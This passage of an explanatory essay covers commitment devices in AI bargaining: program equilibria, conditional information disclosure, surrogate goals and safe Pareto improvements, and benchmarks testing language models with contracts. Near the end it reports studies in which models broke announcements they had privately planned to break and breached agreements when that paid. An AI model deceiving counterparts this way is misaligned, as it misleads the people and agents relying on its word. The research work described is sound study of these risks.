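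Unconditional commitments can clash, so each side might instead make its commitment depend on the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research institute that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, considers a simple version in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each takes a while to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand. Each could instead demand 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. This would seem safer, but it would tell others that the AI will back down from anyone who makes a high demand, so the AI may prefer to commit unconditionally.

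A better condition concerns the rule the other side is following. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this can work in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation brings each player 2 and mutual defection brings 1. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

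Programs of this kind can also secure an even split of the 10. Each side submits a program that waits if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise commits to 7. Two such programs get 5 each, while a side that submits a different program gets at most 3.

Conditional promises can be circular. If each side promises only to do whatever the other does, both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with the promises. If one promises to copy the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with the promises. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proposed a set of simple commitment devices that avoid this circularity and leave players free to play the original game without committing. They proved that, in any two-player game, every feasible outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much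 as that player could secure against a hostile opponent.

In the division example, each side can always secure 3 by waiting, so the theorem allows 5 each, but also 7 and 3 or 3 and 7. It even allows an arrangement in which talks fail 40% of the time and the two sides otherwise split evenly, which gives each only 3 on average. The theorem shows that conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but not that the parties will choose the devices that produce it. If each side submits a program that demands 7 for itself, the original problem returns.

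These devices can also be fragile. Tennenholtz's program defects against any program with different code, even one that would have cooperated, so an extra comment is enough to end cooperation. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld designed more robust programs that respond to the other program's behavior instead of matching its text.

The parties may also have secrets. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 1. The second country has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, so war is worth 6 to it if strong and 2 if weak. The first country thinks the two are equally likely. Offering 6 would keep the peace and leave the first country with 4. Offering 2 gets it 8 if the other is weak and 2 if the other is strong and fights, an average of 5. So it offers 2, and half the time there is a war that neither side would have wanted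 if the first country had known how strong the second was.

In an example from Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), the strong country could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so the strong country keeps its secret. Di Giovanni and Clifton give each side a device that can disclose information only if the other side's device is acceptable. The second country could then let the inspectors in only if the first had bound itself not to attack, and to offer 7 to a strong country and 2 to a weak one. A strong country would get 7 instead of 6, and the first country would get 3 instead of 2.

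Di Giovanni and Clifton proved a similar folk theorem for games with private information. Its equilibria include all the efficient outcomes that give each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. If a player submits a different device, the others share their information with each other but not with that player, and punish that player together. The theorem assumes that players cannot disclose false information, can read each other's devices, and trust a common random signal. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the abilities this requires, and present their result as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve.

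Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, let agents commit without revealing their code. Each agent proposes its own action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. The method depends on an environment that will enforce the deal.

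| Scheme | What the parties rely on | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's programs | Each can read the other's exact code | Cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma |
| Kalai and colleagues | Each device can respond to the other device | Efficient and wasteful outcomes can both be equilibria |
| Di Giovanni and Clifton | Readable devices, truthful disclosure and a trusted random signal | Efficient outcomes can be equilibria despite private information |
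| Zhu and colleagues | The environment enforces proposals that all accept | Cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma |

Verification is the weak point of the schemes that rely on reading code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that they have trouble when agents can't fully inspect the code or can change it after inspection. An agent could bluff by showing a cooperative program and then running another.

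### Safe Pareto improvements

Since conditional commitments don't settle what counts as a fair deal, some researchers try to make failed bargaining less destructive without settling it. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in 2022. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In symbols, let s be the parties' original strategies, f(s) the strategies after the change, and u_i the payoff to party i. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

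u_i(f(s)) ≥ u_i(s)

for every party i and every s in the set under consideration.

One way to achieve this is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless target for threats. Suppose the woman has an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent shares her goals, but also dislikes the burning of a certain blank notebook as much as the publication of her letters. She doesn't care about the notebook. The man would lose 3.9 by burning it, slightly less than the 4 he would lose by publishing the letters. Whichever threat he makes, the agent pays 10 with a probability of 80%, and he carries out the threat if it refuses.

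| What he threatens | Threatener expects | Target expects |
|---|---|---|
| To publish the letters | +6.20 | −18 |
| To burn the notebook | +6.22 | −8 |

He prefers to threaten the notebook, and she loses 10 less on average because a refusal no longer ruins her. Whatever the exact percentage, he gains a little and she gains a lot as long as the agent sometimes refuses, and refuses both threats equally often. Neither of them has to agree that his demand is fair.

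But the arrangement tempts the woman to tell the agent never to pay, since saving a blank notebook doesn't serve her own goals. If the man suspects that she will, he will go back to threatening the letters. The agent therefore has to care about the notebook and decide for itself whether to pay, and the man has to be able to verify both.

Another type of safe Pareto improvement is renegotiation. The parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they fall back on something less destructive than the conflict they had planned. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under renegotiation they make the same demands, but when these clash, both agree to compete for control without doomsday devices. Two armies could likewise agree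 to honour the result of a simulated war.

The main objection is that improving the outcome when both sides commit encourages higher demands. In the division example, suppose that two sides who both commit to 7 get 3 each instead of 0. If each still commits 40% of the time, their expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 4.68. But committing is now never worse than waiting, since it brings 3 against someone who commits and 7 against someone who waits. In the new symmetric equilibrium both always commit, and each gets 3, less than the original 4.2. A smaller fallback also leaves both sides worse off once they adjust to it.

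| Fallback for each side if both commit | Chance that each commits in equilibrium | Each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 |

So the change is safe only if the parties' original strategies stay the same. The agenda discusses two ways of stating this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made had it known from the start that the other side would not take part. Two sides who always commit because they expect a fallback of 3 satisfy only participation independence. They would still always commit against someone who turned out to refuse the fallback, but would have committed only 40% of the time had they known of the refusal beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk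 considers it an open question whether agents need to meet the stricter condition.

In 2024, Di Giovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would choose to take part in renegotiation. The fallback they propose leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything. Their argument assumes that no agent expects taking part to make others bargain harder against it. It also assumes that agents can verify how others would have behaved in different circumstances, which is more demanding than verifying only what they do.

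Parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If one fallback favours one side and another favours the other, they have a new bargaining problem, though with less at stake. Oesterheld has also pointed out that a safe Pareto improvement does better than the strategies it starts from, but this doesn't show that those were the right strategies to compare it with. With the notebook, the woman expects to lose 8 instead of 18. If the man could forecast her answers with 95% accuracy, an ordinary policy of always refusing would lose her only 2.5. She could add a notebook to that policy too, but having a notebook doesn't help her decide which policy to choose.

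The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs would probably use such arrangements anyway, but worries that early decisions might rule them out. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war then killed the people who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Hasty commitments could also prevent an AI from adopting one, especially if surrogate goals work only when adopted before any other commitment.

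The institute plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments or misunderstand the alternatives, and to study when agents would agree to a safe Pareto improvement. It also wants to prepare AI systems to help with the research, though it has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject. The agenda describes planned work, so it isn't evidence that the approach succeeds.

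### Language models with contracts

Researchers have started to give language models contracts and other commitment devices. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios built from a catalogue of AI risks, such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each has the structure of one of six standard games, and 379 are versions of Chicken, in which both sides do badly if neither gives way. The same model played both sides, once per scenario.

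Cobben and colleagues tried to improve the results by adding a description of one of five arrangements to the scenarios. They tested each arrangement in four wordings on six models. Without any arrangement, the models chose the outcome with the highest combined payoff 62% of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3.

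In Chicken, the two sides crashed in 38% of cases with contracts, compared with 26% when they exchanged non-binding messages and 6% without an arrangement. Cobben and colleagues report that models often went straight when told the other party would swerve. Each side in effect treated the other's commitment to yield as a chance to go straight.

This resembles the division example, in which the best response to someone who will wait is to insist on 7. It only partly tests a commitment race, because the models didn't decide whether to bind themselves, and the contracts existed only as text in the prompt. A device that actually removed the option of going straight would have prevented the crashes. One model also played both sides, which leaves out clashes between models that reason differently. In the scenarios without added arrangements, pairs of different models did about 6 points worse than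 models playing themselves.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such differences directly. In each round, three models recorded a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. They played six games of ten rounds each. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, which produced a gap in payoffs from the first round through the last. Models that broke their word had usually already planned to, and in the games with the most deception this was true of more than 90% of broken announcements.

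Contracts can help if their terms can be enforced. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate contracts in a game that combined trading with moving towards a goal. Some contracts were compiled into code, while others were written in ordinary language that had to be interpreted. They found that contracts could produce more cooperation than trading alone. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models left to carry out agreements themselves often broke them when doing so was to their advantage. Telling the models not to do this made breaches less common but often substantially reduced their earnings.
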